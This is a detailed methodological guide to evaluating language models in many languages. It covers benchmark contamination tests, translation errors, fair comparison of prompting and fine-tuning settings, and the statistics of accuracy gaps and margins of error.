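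In the second method, from *Data Contamination Quiz* (2023), the model has to pick out a question's original wording from a set of altered versions. GPT-4.1 wrote four altered versions of each question by replacing words with synonyms. Because models often choose some answer positions more than others, the team first showed only the altered versions and a "none of these" option, then put the original in positions the model had rarely chosen. A model guessing at random would pick the original 20% of the time.

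| Test | Released | Model-language pairs flagged by the paraphrase test | Original wording recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | 2019 | 19 of 28 (67.9%) | 32.6% |
| MGSM | 2022 | 35 of 77 (45.5%) | 30.9% |
| Global MMLU | 2024 | 5 of 292 (1.7%) | 17.5% |
| INCLUDE, a knowledge test in 44 languages | 2024 | 3 of 308 (1.0%) | 18.8% |
| FLORES | 2021 | 15 of 1,252 (1.2%) | Not tested |

The paraphrase test's threshold would flag about 5% of clean cases by accident. The flag rates for Global MMLU and INCLUDE are below that, and their recognition rates are no better than guessing, so neither method gives evidence of contamination. Both methods point to contamination in PAWS-X and MGSM, which have been public for longer. The seven models in the audit all had open weights and at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest commercial models.

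Contamination of MGSM also complicates the results of Peter and colleagues, as they acknowledge. In the audit, models recognised the original wording in 44.0% of the English questions and 29.6% of the questions in other languages. If the models remember the English version better, part of the accuracy gap between English and the other languages comes from memory.

The paraphrase method is weaker when evaluators apply it to an existing test. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) introduced it for unpublished texts. The owner makes several reworded versions, releases one and keeps the rest private, so a model's preference for the released version suggests that the model trained on that version. The paper rules out using the method on texts already published. In the audit, the originals and the paraphrases had different authors, so one kind could be easier for a model for reasons unrelated to memory.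 PAWS-X poses an extra risk because its task is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and paraphrasing them may change the answer.

### The conflict over FLORES

FLORES shows almost no contamination in the audit, but Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram (2024), in *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks*, found signs of it in all seven models they tested. They checked whether a model assigns a higher probability to the sentences in their published order than in a shuffled order, as a model trained on the published file should.

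The two figures measure different things because the order test gave one verdict per model, based on all the languages together, while the paraphrase test gave one for each language. A model that had memorised FLORES in four of 204 languages might count as contaminated in the order test, but the paraphrase test would flag only 2% of its languages.

The order test could also raise false alarms on FLORES. It assumes that the items have no natural order, but the 3,001 sentences come from only 842 articles. Neighbouring sentences often form a continuous passage, which is why Bandarkar and colleagues could build a reading test from them. A model might assign a higher probability to the published order only because the text makes sense that way.

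The paraphrase test, however, could miss real contamination. BLOOMZ is known to be contaminated because its developers trained it to translate using FLORES. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much its output overlapped with the human translations, on a scale from 0 to 100. BLOOMZ scored between 40 and 90 when translating FLORES into eight of the languages they tested, including Tamil, Malayalam and Odia. On two other collections, its translations from English into those three languages scored close to zero.

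The team then gave BLOOMZ reworded versions of the FLORES sentences. In Tamil it still often scored above 60, so it could recall a memorised translation without seeing the exact original. Such a model might score well on both the original and paraphrased versions of a test, so comparing the two scores might not reveal the memorisation.

Tan and colleagues also examined Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which the order test had flagged, and found little sign that it had memorised FLORES. A direct search of training data is more informative where the data are available. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) reports such a search in 208 languages for the opening of each FLORES sentence. The data's compilers had tried to exclude FLORES. The search found no matches in 72% of the languages and a notable number only in Samoan, which had 7,155.

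This evidence makes it unlikely that most models have memorised FLORES in most languages. But it can't rule out contamination in a particular model and language, and the Samoan case shows that contamination can affect low-resource languages too.

A leak of FLORES could affect Belebele, SIB-200 and most of mSTEB's text tasks, because they all use its sentences. FLORES doesn't contain Belebele's answers or SIB-200's labels, but a model that has seen a Samoan passage beside its English translation may be able to answer by remembering the English. Bandarkar and colleagues therefore published BLOOMZ's results but left them out of their analysis. BLOOMZ's average of 43.2 suggests that having seen the passages is far from enough to do well. The audit did not test whether Belebele's own questions had leaked, which is a separate risk.

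### Why low-resource languages can look cleaner than they are

Both methods in the audit use a language model to write the altered questions, and that model is weaker in low-resource languages. Clumsy paraphrases add noise to the comparison with the originals, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

The wording quiz has a similar problem. GPT-4.1 changed an average of 48.1% of the text in the English version of Global MMLU, but only 5.8% in the Amharic version of AfriMGSM, an African extension of MGSM. When five options are almost identical, even a model that has memorised the original may be unable to pick it out. Changes were below 10% in eight of the 85 combinations of test and language, and Uppadhyay and colleagues consider low scores there uninformative. Misspelled alternatives can have the opposite effect by making the original easy to spot.

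Suppose that 50 of 100 tests have leaked in English and that the same number have leaked in Amharic. If a method detects 80% of the leaks in English and 10% in Amharic, it flags 40 English tests and 5 Amharic ones. English then appears to have eight times as many leaks as Amharic, although the true rate is the same.

Small differences in recognition rate between models or languages mean little, because the rate also depends on the test name given in the quiz. The team happened to have the same 100 English questions under two names, and changing only the name shifted the rate by 9.7 points on average and by 23 points for one model.

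### Checks an evaluator can afford

The most useful check is to have a native speaker review a random sample of questions in each language. The reviewer should answer the questions without seeing the key before comparing them with the English version. This gives a rough human score and a list of errors. The reviewer should see each question with its passage and options, because some errors only show up when the three are read together.

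Fifty questions are enough to find a translation as bad as the Jinghpaw one, but not to detect small differences in quality. If 27 of 50 are correct, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. Taguchi and colleagues used the first 50 sentences in the file, but a random sample is better because neighbouring sentences often come from the same article.

Where models already do well, evaluators can also look for questions that most strong models answer correctly in English but not in the other language. Peter and colleagues found many of the errors in MGSM this way, and the method requires only the models' individual answers. A mistranslation is especially likely if the models all give the same wrong answer. The English originals need checking too, and the team changed 22 of the 250.

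This method misses errors that don't prevent models from answering correctly. In one German problem, "Tuesday" had become "Thursday", but most models inferred the intended meaning. The method is also of little use in languages such as Nigerian Fulfulde, where models fail most questions anyway. A native speaker should confirm each suspected error before anyone changes the question. Otherwise, the evaluator may remove questions just because they are hard.

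Evaluators can check for contamination by writing a small parallel set of new questions and keeping it private. The hidden part of FLORES works this way, but Belebele uses none of it. Suppose a model scores 85 in English and 60 in Zulu on a public test, but 75 and 59 on the private one. The gap falls from 25 points to 16, which suggests that the model had seen some of the public English questions.

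This comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard. Evaluators can check this by running both on an older model whose training ended before the public test came out. If the older model scores about the same on both sets in each language, differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain the newer model's drop. Questions sent to a commercial model pass through its developer's servers, so evaluators should first make sure the developer won't use them for training.

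## Comparing zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned results fairly

A model's score depends on the questions and on how the evaluator prepares the model to answer them. One model may get only a line of instructions, while another is first trained on thousands of similar solved questions. Results tables often list several of these arrangements, which researchers call settings, together, and readers can easily mistake a difference in setting for a difference in how well the models handle a language.

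### What each setting gives the model

Besides the test question, an evaluator can give the model instructions, solved examples in the prompt, labelled data for fine-tuning, or a machine translation. The instructions, examples and labelled data may be in English or in the language of the test. The usual names for settings do not specify all of these choices, and a few have more than one meaning.

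"Zero-shot" has two common meanings. For a prompted model, it means a prompt without solved examples. In work on masked language models, it often means the model has had no labelled data in the test language, although it may have had plenty in English. Bandarkar and colleagues use it both ways, for chat models given no solved questions and for masked models fine-tuned on thousands of them. It is clearer to keep "zero-shot" for prompting and to call the other setting cross-lingual transfer.

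*MEGA* (Ahuja, Diddee and colleagues, 2023), which compared OpenAI's models on 16 datasets, used "zero-shot" in a third way. Its "zero-shot cross-lingual" prompts contained solved examples in English, usually eight, followed by a question in another language, which makes them few-shot prompts.

"Few-shot" can be ambiguous too. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (Vajjala and Shimangaud, 2025) tested "few-shot fine-tuning", which adjusts a model's weights on ten solved examples per label.

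The table sorts Belebele's settings by what the model received.

| Setting | Instructions | Examples in the prompt | Data for fine-tuning | Machine-translated part | What counts as the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned in English | None | None | About 67,500 English questions | None | Option the classifier picks |
| Translate-train | None | None | Up to 650,000 questions in all the target languages | Training questions | Option the classifier picks |
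| Five-shot | None | Five, in English | None | None | Letter with the highest probability |
| Zero-shot | In English | None | None | None | Letter in the written reply |
| Zero-shot, translated instructions | In the language of the test | None | None | Instructions | Letter in the written reply |
| Translate-test | In English | None | None | Test questions, into English | Letter in the written reply |

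Llama 2 70B averaged 47.7 outside English in the five-shot setting, and its chat version averaged 41.2 in the zero-shot setting. The two results also differ in the model and in how the team read the answers, so the 6.5-point gap can't be attributed to the five examples alone.

### Transfer against prompting on SIB-200

Adelani and colleagues compared cross-lingual transfer with prompting on SIB-200, the topic classification test in 205 languages and dialects. They fine-tuned XLM-R on the 701 English training sentences and tested it in every language. They gave the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 a short English prompt without examples. XLM-R scored below 70 in 81 languages and GPT-4 in 132. They concluded that, for many languages, transfer from a high-resource language works much better than prompting.

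These scores are far too old for judging current models, but they show how a difference in setting can be mistaken for a difference between languages. In English, XLM-R scored 92.1 and GPT-4 scored 76.6, so GPT-4 would fall below 70 in another language if it lost more than 6.6 points, while XLM-R would have to lose more than 22.1.

The same problem affects the averages. The paper's summary table gives XLM-R 69.1 and GPT-4 48.7, a difference of 20.4 points, but 15.5 of those points already exist in English. Only the other 4.9 reflect a steeper drop for GPT-4. Even that figure is too high for the typical language, because these averages give every language family the same weight, however few languages it has. The full results, with every language weighted equally, look like this:

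| | XLM-R, fine-tuned in English | GPT-4, zero-shot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.2 | 76.6 | 15.6 |
| Average of all languages | 68.8 | 52.6 | 16.2 |
| Drop from English | 23.4 | 24.0 | 0.6 |

(XLM-R's English score is 0.1 points higher in the full results than in the summary.) A difference of 0.6 points is negligible on a test with 204 sentences, where GPT-4's English score has a margin of error of about 6 points. GPT-4 scored higher in Spanish, Italian and Russian than in English.

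A threshold relative to each model's English score gives a fairer count. A score of 70 is 76% of XLM-R's English score, and 76% of GPT-4's English score is about 58. XLM-R scored below 70 in 81 languages and GPT-4 scored below 58 in 98, so the difference between them shrinks from 51 languages to 17.

The two models also did badly in different languages. XLM-R was weak in many languages missing from its original training data, and GPT-4 beat it in some of them, including Maori (60.0 for GPT-4 against 32.4 for XLM-R) and Tajik (61.6 against 37.5). GPT-4 did much worse than XLM-R in other languages, including Basque (53.1 against 89.2).

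With the models of 2023, someone who had 701 labelled English sentences and needed to sort text by topic would usually have done better to fine-tune XLM-R than to send GPT-4 that prompt. But the results don't show that XLM-R's abilities carried over to other languages better than GPT-4's did.

"Fine-tuned" is too vague, because scores can depend on whether the model was fine-tuned in the language being tested. Fine-tuning XLM-R separately on labelled sentences in each language, instead of only on English ones, raised its average from 68.8 to 76.1. Most of the gain came in languages that were not in XLM-R's pretraining data. The score rose from 36.1 to 66.0 in Tumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, but only from 90.1 to 90.7 in Hindi. Replacing the English training sentences with French, Arabic or Chinese ones changed the average by half a point or less.

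### Learning the annotators' habits

GPT-4 could certainly read a simple English sentence, so the most likely reason for its low score in English is that it had no information about how the annotators used the labels. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.44). XLM-R was trained on 701 sentences with their final labels, so it could learn, for example, whether sentences about the heart usually go under science or health. GPT-4 was given only the names of the topics, so it could choose a reasonable label and still be marked wrong because the annotators had chosen a different one.

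Adelani and colleagues themselves note that it is hard to fit detailed criteria into a prompt and that solved examples might have helped.

Later studies fit this explanation. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) compared prompted models, including GPT-5, with fine-tuned versions of XLM-R in English and five South Slavic languages. The prompts defined each label. On sentiment in parliamentary speeches (3 labels), most prompted models matched or beat the fine-tuned one. On the genre of web texts (8 labels) and on topics (17 or 22), the fine-tuned models beat most of the prompted ones. The researchers attribute this advantage to label sets that follow specific guidelines, which a model can learn from labelled data. The fine-tuned model's biggest lead, on genre in South Slavic languages, is less convincing because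 the test's makers had removed difficult texts from those languages but not from English.

Vajjala and Shimangaud found much the same in eight languages. They used the same version of GPT-4 as the SIB-200 study. It beat a classifier trained on all the labelled data on sentiment, but lost on the other three tasks, which had between 6 and 60 labels. One of those tasks sorts Bible verses into recommendation, faith, description, sin, grace and violence, and anyone would find it hard to apply those categories consistently from their names alone.

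Fine-tuning did not make results more even across languages. Averaged over the four tasks, the gap between the best and worst language was 13 points for prompted GPT-4 and 23 for a fine-tuned multilingual BERT, an older masked language model. That difference may be due more to BERT than to fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap was 15 points with prompting and 17 with fine-tuning. The eight languages tested were Arabic, English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, so the results don't show whether the same is true for low-resource languages.

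### Reading the answer

A fine-tuned classifier always picks one of the available labels, but a prompted model writes text and can lose points when the evaluator finds no valid label in its reply.

On SIB-200, XLM-R, fine-tuned in English, scored at least 22% in every language, but GPT-4 scored below the chance level of 14% in 25 languages. GPT-4 scored 6.6% in Aymara, which suggests that many of its replies did not name a valid topic.

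GPT-4 scored 0 on Santali, a language of India and neighbouring countries. Always answering "geography", the rarest topic, would have given 17 right answers out of 204, so a score of 0 is almost impossible unless most replies matched no label. The Aymara figure is weaker evidence of this. Many of the published scores, including 6.6 and 76.6, don't correspond to a whole number of sentences out of 204, so they may be averages of several runs or a measure other than plain accuracy. Some of those measures can fall below 14 even when a model keeps repeating one valid label.

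The prompt may have caused some of these failures. It asked whether the text was a piece of news about science, technology, travel and so on, which is grammatically a yes-or-no question. A reply of "yes" doesn't name a topic, and neither does a reply that the model doesn't know the language.

Ahuja and colleagues found that on XCOPA, a test of cause-and-effect reasoning, GPT-3.5 often responded to questions in Quechua and Haitian Creole by apologising that it did not understand the language when the solved examples were in English. It almost never did this when the examples were in the same language as the question. Each apology counted as a wrong answer, so some of the low scores reflected refusals to answer.

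Replies in the wrong form have become rarer in most models but have not disappeared. In tests by Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a small open-weight model, invented labels for 8% of the news articles, while four other models did so for under 1%. Vajjala and Shimangaud told models to give only a label, but some open-weight models added explanations in up to 10% of their replies, and these replies all counted as errors.

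*DEEPSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tests models on five tasks in 12 Southeast Asian languages. In one task, models must copy the answer to a question from a passage, and the score measures how many words the reply shares with the reference answer. GPT-5.6-Luna scored 73.8 in English and 65.8 in the low-resource languages, while Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 87.9 and 81.7. GPT-5.6-Luna lost points because it often paraphrased the answer instead of copying it. Gemini-3.7-Flash led by 15.9 points in the low-resource languages, but it also led by 14.1 points in English.

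The way answers are read can also penalise some languages more than others. Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Thai have their own numerals, and Han and colleagues found that models often answered in Western digits when the passage used the local ones. These answers are correct but do not match the text. Converting all digits to one form before comparing them would fix this.

For multiple-choice questions, evaluators can avoid invalid replies by taking the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, as Bandarkar and colleagues did for Llama 2 in the five-shot setting. Suppose a model writes a valid letter for 60% of the questions in some language and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%. If the highest-probability letter is right for a quarter of the remaining questions, the score rises to 40%. The method requires access to the probabilities, which not every commercial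 service provides.

### Solved examples

Examples in a prompt show the model what a good answer looks like, which can help or hurt its performance. Han and colleagues compared prompts with no examples to prompts with three examples that gave only the final answers. Models performed notably worse with the examples on mathematics and science questions that require reasoning, but the examples helped most models on question answering and summarisation.

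The team attributes the lower few-shot scores to models imitating the short answers in the examples and skipping the working. The zero-shot prompts included instructions to reason step by step. If this explanation is right, the result is weak evidence about whether examples help in general, because examples with full working might have had the opposite effect. It does show that a few-shot score can be lower than a zero-shot score for reasons unrelated to language.

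The language of the examples also matters. Bandarkar and colleagues used English examples for all 122 language variants, so the examples and the question were in the same language only for English. This mismatch may explain some of Llama 2's accuracy gap between English and other languages, but the study did not test how much. In *MEGA*, English examples often worked as well as examples in the test language for one of OpenAI's models, text-davinci-003. They worked less well for GPT-3.5-Turbo, especially on XCOPA, where the refusals occurred.

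Few-shot results also depend partly on chance, since they can change with the choice of examples and even their order. Bandarkar and colleagues averaged three few-shot runs. Adding more examples does not replace repeating the test, because performance in *MEGA* was often stable beyond eight examples.

### The language of instructions and reasoning

Evaluators usually write instructions in English, whatever language they are testing. This could put other languages at a disadvantage, so Bandarkar and colleagues machine-translated the instructions for Llama-2-chat 70B. Across the languages tested, the model averaged 38.7 with translated instructions and 44.9 with English ones.

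The results varied more by language than the average suggests. With translated instructions, accuracy fell below chance in about 25 languages, probably because the model did not understand what kind of reply to give. The model already did badly in most of these languages. Results in the other languages were mixed, with the largest gains where the model already scored well. The team concluded that English instructions are not the main reason for the gap. That seems right for this model, although instructions written by native speakers might have done better than machine translations.

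English can also have an advantage when evaluators choose a prompt by its score on English questions. Ahuja and colleagues tried several English prompts on English questions and used the best-scoring one for every language. When they chose a prompt separately for two languages on XCOPA, accuracy rose in Haitian Creole and fell in Tamil. They based each choice on only 100 questions, so the fall in Tamil may be due to chance.

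When models write out their reasoning, the language they reason in may also affect their accuracy. Han and colleagues tested this on mathematics and science questions. Reasoning in English was at least as accurate as reasoning in the language of the question, and its advantage was larger in low-resource languages and in science. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the choice made almost no difference in mathematics. But the instructions in the prompt were in the same language as the reasoning, so the difference in accuracy could come from the instructions, the reasoning or both.

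A limit on reasoning length can also be unfair, because evaluators set it in tokens, the pieces into which a tokenizer cuts text, and some languages need many more tokens than others for the same content. In the team's comparison, GPT-5's tokenizer used nearly seven times as many tokens for Lao as for English, and Gemini-3-Pro's used 2.3 times as many. With GPT-5's tokenizer, 7,000 tokens hold only about as much reasoning in Lao as 1,000 tokens hold in English.

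### Translating the questions or the training data

In the translate-test setting, the evaluator machine-translates each question into English before giving it to the model. Bandarkar and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-chat 70B in 91 languages. The model averaged 57.1 on the translations and 44.1 on the originals. It scored higher with translation in 68 languages, and clearly higher on the originals only in German and Italian.

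The model scored 78.8 in English, so translation reduced its average gap from 34.7 points to 21.7. The remaining gap includes the translation system's errors, so a translate-test score measures the translation system and the model together. That is useful to someone building a product, but it can't show how well the model reads Zulu. The gain may also be larger on Belebele than in everyday use, because Belebele's passages were first written in English and are probably easier to translate back than text people wrote in their own language.

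Ahuja and colleagues also found that translation into English helped OpenAI's 2023 models a lot in low-resource languages but made little difference in high-resource ones. On XStoryCloze, the story-ending test, GPT-4 scored 77.6 on the Burmese questions and 93.2 on English translations of them. But translation did not always close most of the gap. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 49.1 on XNLI in Urdu and 54.0 after translation, compared with 76.2 in English.

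The setting doesn't suit every task. Ahuja and colleagues left it out for most question answering and for tasks that label individual words, because an answer or label in the English translation has no simple counterpart in the original text.

Translate-train machine-translates the training data and leaves the test unchanged. On Belebele, it raised XLM-R's average score outside English from 53.8 to 58.8. The English score also rose, from 76.2 to 78.7, so the gap narrowed by only 2.5 points. Part of the improvement may come from more training. The model trained in English went through 67,500 questions three or four times, for a total of 200,000 to 270,000, while the model trained on translated data went through up to 650,000 questions once.

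### A protocol for comparing settings

1. Use the same questions in the same languages for every setting. Llama-2-chat averaged 41.2 over all the languages in Belebele except English, but 44.1 over the 91 in the translation experiment. Comparing 57.1 with 41.2 would therefore overstate the benefit of translation by 2.9 points.

2. Read all answers in the same way. If one model can only produce written replies, use written replies for every prompted model. Publish the percentage of invalid replies in each language, since a low score with many invalid replies needs a different remedy from a low score with none.

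3. Decide in advance which language the instructions and examples will be in, and keep to it. English instructions are a reasonable default. When choosing between prompts, try them in several languages, including at least one low-resource language.

4. Draw the solved examples several times, for instance five, and report the average and the range. On a parallel test set, use the same examples in every language, so that one language doesn't get more helpful ones by luck. For reasoning tasks, the examples should include the working.

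5. Match the labelled data. On SIB-200, an evaluator could fine-tune one model on the 701 training sentences and give the other a selection of them as examples, together with a definition of each topic. The prompted model would still see less data, but it would have some evidence of how the annotators used the labels. To compare fine-tuning and prompting as methods, use the same model for both.

6. State the reasoning budget, meaning whether the model may reason before answering, in which language and for how many tokens. Check how often replies hit the limit in each language. If Lao replies stop early and English ones don't, raise the limit for both.

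7. Report each setting's score and its drop from its own English score. The score shows which system works best in a language, and the drop shows how much performance it loses outside English.

Reporting only the drop from English to other languages can be just as misleading as reporting only the score. In the South Slavic study, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the smallest drop of eight models on topics in parliamentary speeches, with an average score in the other languages 3 points below its English score, compared with 5 points for GPT-5. But GPT-3.5-Turbo ranked second to last overall, and its drop was small partly because it did poorly in English too.

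## Scoring one language and measuring its gap

When evaluators calculate a model's accuracy in one language, they have to count questions without a valid reply as wrong, or a model could raise its score by refusing the hard ones. They should resend any requests that failed for technical reasons.

Very low scores need checking before anyone interprets them. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang et al., 2025) tested models on 11,759 exam questions in each of 29 languages. Each question has ten possible answers, so random guessing would score about 10%. InternLM3-8B, a small open-weight model, scored 28.9% in Serbian and 0.0% in Czech. The Czech score, like GPT-4's zero in Santali, was probably caused by the format of the model's replies or the program that read them.

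Many models also answer the same question differently from run to run. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) asked each question ten times and scored it by the share of correct replies. Repetition reduces the effect of this randomness on the score, but it can't make up for a small number of questions.

### Three ways to express a gap

Evaluators can compare a score with the English score in three ways:

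- The difference is the English score minus the other score. This is the gap to English.
- The ratio is the other score divided by the English score.
- The chance-corrected ratio is the same division after subtracting the chance level from both scores.

Llama 2 70B scores 90.9 on Belebele in English and 47.7 on average in other languages, a difference of 43.2 points and a ratio of 52%. This ratio overstates how much of its English ability the model keeps, because guessing every answer would score 25, or 28% of the English score. The chance-corrected ratio is (47.7 − 25) / (90.9 − 25), or 34%.

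The correction matters most for the weakest languages:

| Llama 2 70B on Belebele | Score | Difference from English | Ratio | Chance-corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 84.6 | 6.3 | 93% | 90% |
| Average outside English | 47.7 | 43.2 | 52% | 34% |
| Zulu | 29.7 | 61.2 | 33% | 7% |
| Nigerian Fulfulde | 24.9 | 66.0 | 27% | 0% |

The correction assumes that a model either can identify the right answer or guesses at random. If it can identify the right answer to a share *k* of the questions and the chance level is *c*, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*. Solving for *k* gives the chance-corrected accuracy, (accuracy − *c*) / (1 − *c*). Real models can often rule out some options without identifying the right one. A model that rules out two wrong options out of four on every question and then guesses will score 50%, or 33% after correction, although it can't identify any of the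 right answers. The correction also makes little sense when many replies are invalid, since a model that names no option isn't guessing among the options.

The choice of measure can change which model looks better. Suppose model A scores 90% in English and 60% in Swahili on a test with four options, while model B scores 60% and 42%. Model B has the smaller difference (18 points against 30) and the higher ratio (70% against 67%). After chance correction, model A keeps 54% of its English performance and model B only 49%. Publishing both scores and the chance level lets readers calculate all three measures.

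### Chance correction on Global PIQA

Chance correction has a larger effect when there are fewer options, and the native part of *Global PIQA* has only two. In the first version, from October 2025, the best model averaged 95.6 in Western European languages and 80.2 in Sub-Saharan African ones. After correction, these scores become 91.2 and 60.4, and the gap doubles from 15.4 to 30.8 points. A gap always doubles with two options, because the correction divides by 50 instead of 100. With four options it grows by a third, and with ten by a ninth. Since the native questions differ between languages, part of the gap in *Global PIQA* may come from questions being harder in some languages.

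The current version also has results for the parallel part, where guessing scores 25. At least one model scores 90 or more in all but six of the 131 language varieties. The best scores are 100 in English, 94 in Zulu and 93 in Yoruba. They are lowest in two Nigerian languages, Idoma at 37 and Ekpeye at 32 or 33 (the paper gives both figures). Models that people can download and run themselves score lower. The best one tested, Gemma 4 31B, averaged 88.1 in European languages and 60.5 in Sub-Saharan African ones.

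Chance correction also makes it easier to compare the two parts of the test. In Lingala, a language of Central Africa, the best score is 92 on the parallel questions and 72 on the native ones. The organisers cautiously read this 20-point drop as a sign that models handle the language better than the culture. With correction, the scores are 89 and 44, a drop of 45 points.

### How large the margin of error is

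A test contains only some of the questions its makers could have written, and another set would give a slightly different score. The usual 95% margin of error, with the score *p* in percent and *n* questions, is

1.96 × √(*p* × (100 − *p*) / *n*)

For a score of 50 on Belebele's 900 questions, the square root is 1.67 and the margin is 3.3 points. For a score of 70 on SIB-200's 204 sentences, the margin is 6.3 points. Halving the margin requires four times as many questions.

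| Test | Questions scored | Margin at 50% | Margin at 70% | Margin at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Global PIQA*, native | 100 | ±9.8 | ±9.0 | ±5.9 |
| SIB-200 | 204 | ±6.9 | ±6.3 | ±4.1 |
| MMLU-ProX, short version | 588 | ±4.0 | ±3.7 | ±2.4 |
| Belebele | 900 | ±3.3 | ±3.0 | ±2.0 |
| MMLU-ProX, full version | 11,759 | ±0.9 | ±0.8 | ±0.5 |

Llama 2's score of 29.7 in Zulu has a margin of 3.0 points, so its true accuracy is probably between 26.7 and 32.7, which is only slightly above chance. The best Ekpeye score on *Global PIQA* has a margin of about 9 points because there are only 101 questions, so even the best model may have been guessing. The highest of many models' scores also tends to be inflated by luck.

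Correcting for chance multiplies the gap and its margin of error by the same factor. On a test with two answer options per question, that factor is two, so a gap of 15.4 points becomes 30.8 and a margin of 9 points becomes 18. The corrected gap is therefore no stronger evidence of a real difference than the uncorrected one.

The formula fails near 0% and 100%. For a perfect score it gives a margin of zero, but a model that answers all 103 parallel questions in *Global PIQA* correctly could still have a true accuracy of about 97%. The Wilson interval, which most statistics software offers, is more accurate for such scores.

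The margin accounts only for chance in which questions are in the test, not for the effects of a bad translation, an unsuitable prompt or contamination.

### Two questions on one passage

The formula treats every question as independent evidence, but Belebele's 900 questions cover 488 passages, of which 412 have two questions and 76 have one. A model that misunderstands a passage may well get both questions wrong, so the second answer adds less information than a question on a new passage would.

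The effect depends on how strongly the two answers are correlated. If they are unrelated, the margin at 50% stays at 3.3 points. It grows to 3.9 points with a correlation of 0.5, and to 4.5 if the two answers are always both right or both wrong.

Evaluators can allow for the correlation without knowing it by using the bootstrap, which estimates the margin by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing results. For Belebele, a program would pick 488 passages at random, allowing repeats, and calculate the score on their questions. After doing this 1,000 times, it would take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. The program has to draw whole passages, because drawing single questions would ignore the correlation.

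### Comparing two languages on the same questions

A gap has a wider margin of error than either score because both scores contain error. With a parallel test set, some of that error cancels. A question that is hard in English is usually hard in Swahili too, so a test with too many hard questions lowers both scores but changes the gap less.

Suppose a model answers 810 of 900 questions correctly in English and 788 in Swahili. The scores are 90.0 and 87.6, and the gap is 2.4 points. The answers to each question might break down like this:

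| | Right in Swahili | Wrong in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 760 | 50 |
| Wrong in English | 28 | 62 |

If the evaluator treats the two scores as unrelated, the gap has a margin of 2.9 points, so there may be no gap at all. A paired comparison looks only at the 78 questions where the two languages gave different results. If the model were equally good in both, these questions should split about evenly, but they split 50 to 28. The margin shrinks to 1.9 points, which puts the true gap somewhere between 0.5 and 4.4. (McNemar's test is the standard significance test for this kind of table. This example leaves out the effect of shared passages.)

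The same table shows that of the 810 questions the model got right in English, it also got 760, or 94%, right in Swahili. Some researchers call this percentage the transfer score.

Most publications give only the percentage for each language, so readers can't do a paired comparison. They can instead combine the two margins of error by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root. On parallel questions the combined margin is usually too wide, which makes it a cautious estimate. Evaluators can make paired comparisons possible by publishing the model's answer to every question.

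### Testing 122 languages at once

A 95% margin gives a false alarm about one time in 20. This is tolerable for a single comparison, but Belebele allows 121 comparisons with English. If a model were equally good in every language, about six of them would show a significant difference. The false alarms also tend to occur together, because every comparison uses the same English score. If that score is high by luck, many languages will seem to lag at once.

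Comparing every language with every other makes the problem much worse. There are 7,381 possible pairs, so about 369 would look different by chance.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted 5% risk by the number of comparisons. For 121 comparisons, 1.96 in the formula becomes about 3.53, and a margin of 3.3 points grows to 5.9. The wider margin hardly matters for Llama 2's 61-point gap in Zulu, but it can matter a lot for newer models, whose gaps are often only a few points. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged languages, which is often enough for deciding which languages to examine further.

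Picking out the best and worst languages is risky for the same reason. If a model's true accuracy were 50 in all 122 variants and its errors in different languages were unrelated, its lowest score would typically be about 46 and its highest about 54. Chance can also move a language's score across a cut-off such as 50. A developer who wants to improve a model's worst language should first retest the model in that language on new questions.

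### Whether English is the right reference

Measuring gaps against English means assuming that the model performs best in English, which is not always true. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 with native speakers of 12 languages. All three models are now well behind the best available.

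The test had 40 short scenarios, each with a yes-or-no question. In one, John deceived Mary, and Lucy was deceived by Mary. The question was whether Mary deceived Lucy. Linguists adapted the English originals into their own native languages, changing a word where a direct translation was impossible. Forty native speakers of each language took the test, 480 people in all. They saw every question three times in random order and answered in one word. Each model did the same in 40 separate runs per language. An answer such as "unclear" counted as wrong.

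The table shows the team's estimates of accuracy for half of the languages.

| Language | Native speakers | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Italian | 94 | 89 | 91 | 93 |
| Catalan | 94 | 92 | 87 | 77 |
| English | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| Greek | 94 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Japanese | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

English ranked sixth of the 12 languages for GPT-4o and eighth for DeepSeek-V3. It wasn't first for Grok-3 either, but the differences among that model's top five languages, which included English, were not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

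Native speakers scored between 94 and 98 in every language, so the low scores in Japanese come from the models, not from harder questions, at least on this kind of sentence. The size of the gap also depends on the reference. DeepSeek-V3's Japanese score is 24 points below its English score, 40 below its Spanish score and 47 below the score of Japanese speakers.

There is weaker evidence that Spanish is easier for models than English. Forty runs measure a model's accuracy on these 40 scenarios precisely, but the scenarios are few and all of a similar type. A few that happened to be clearer in Spanish could change the ranking. Moskvina and colleagues also found that all three models did better in languages with vocabulary closer to Spanish. However, they chose Spanish as the point of comparison because it had scored highest, so this finding partly repeats the first result.

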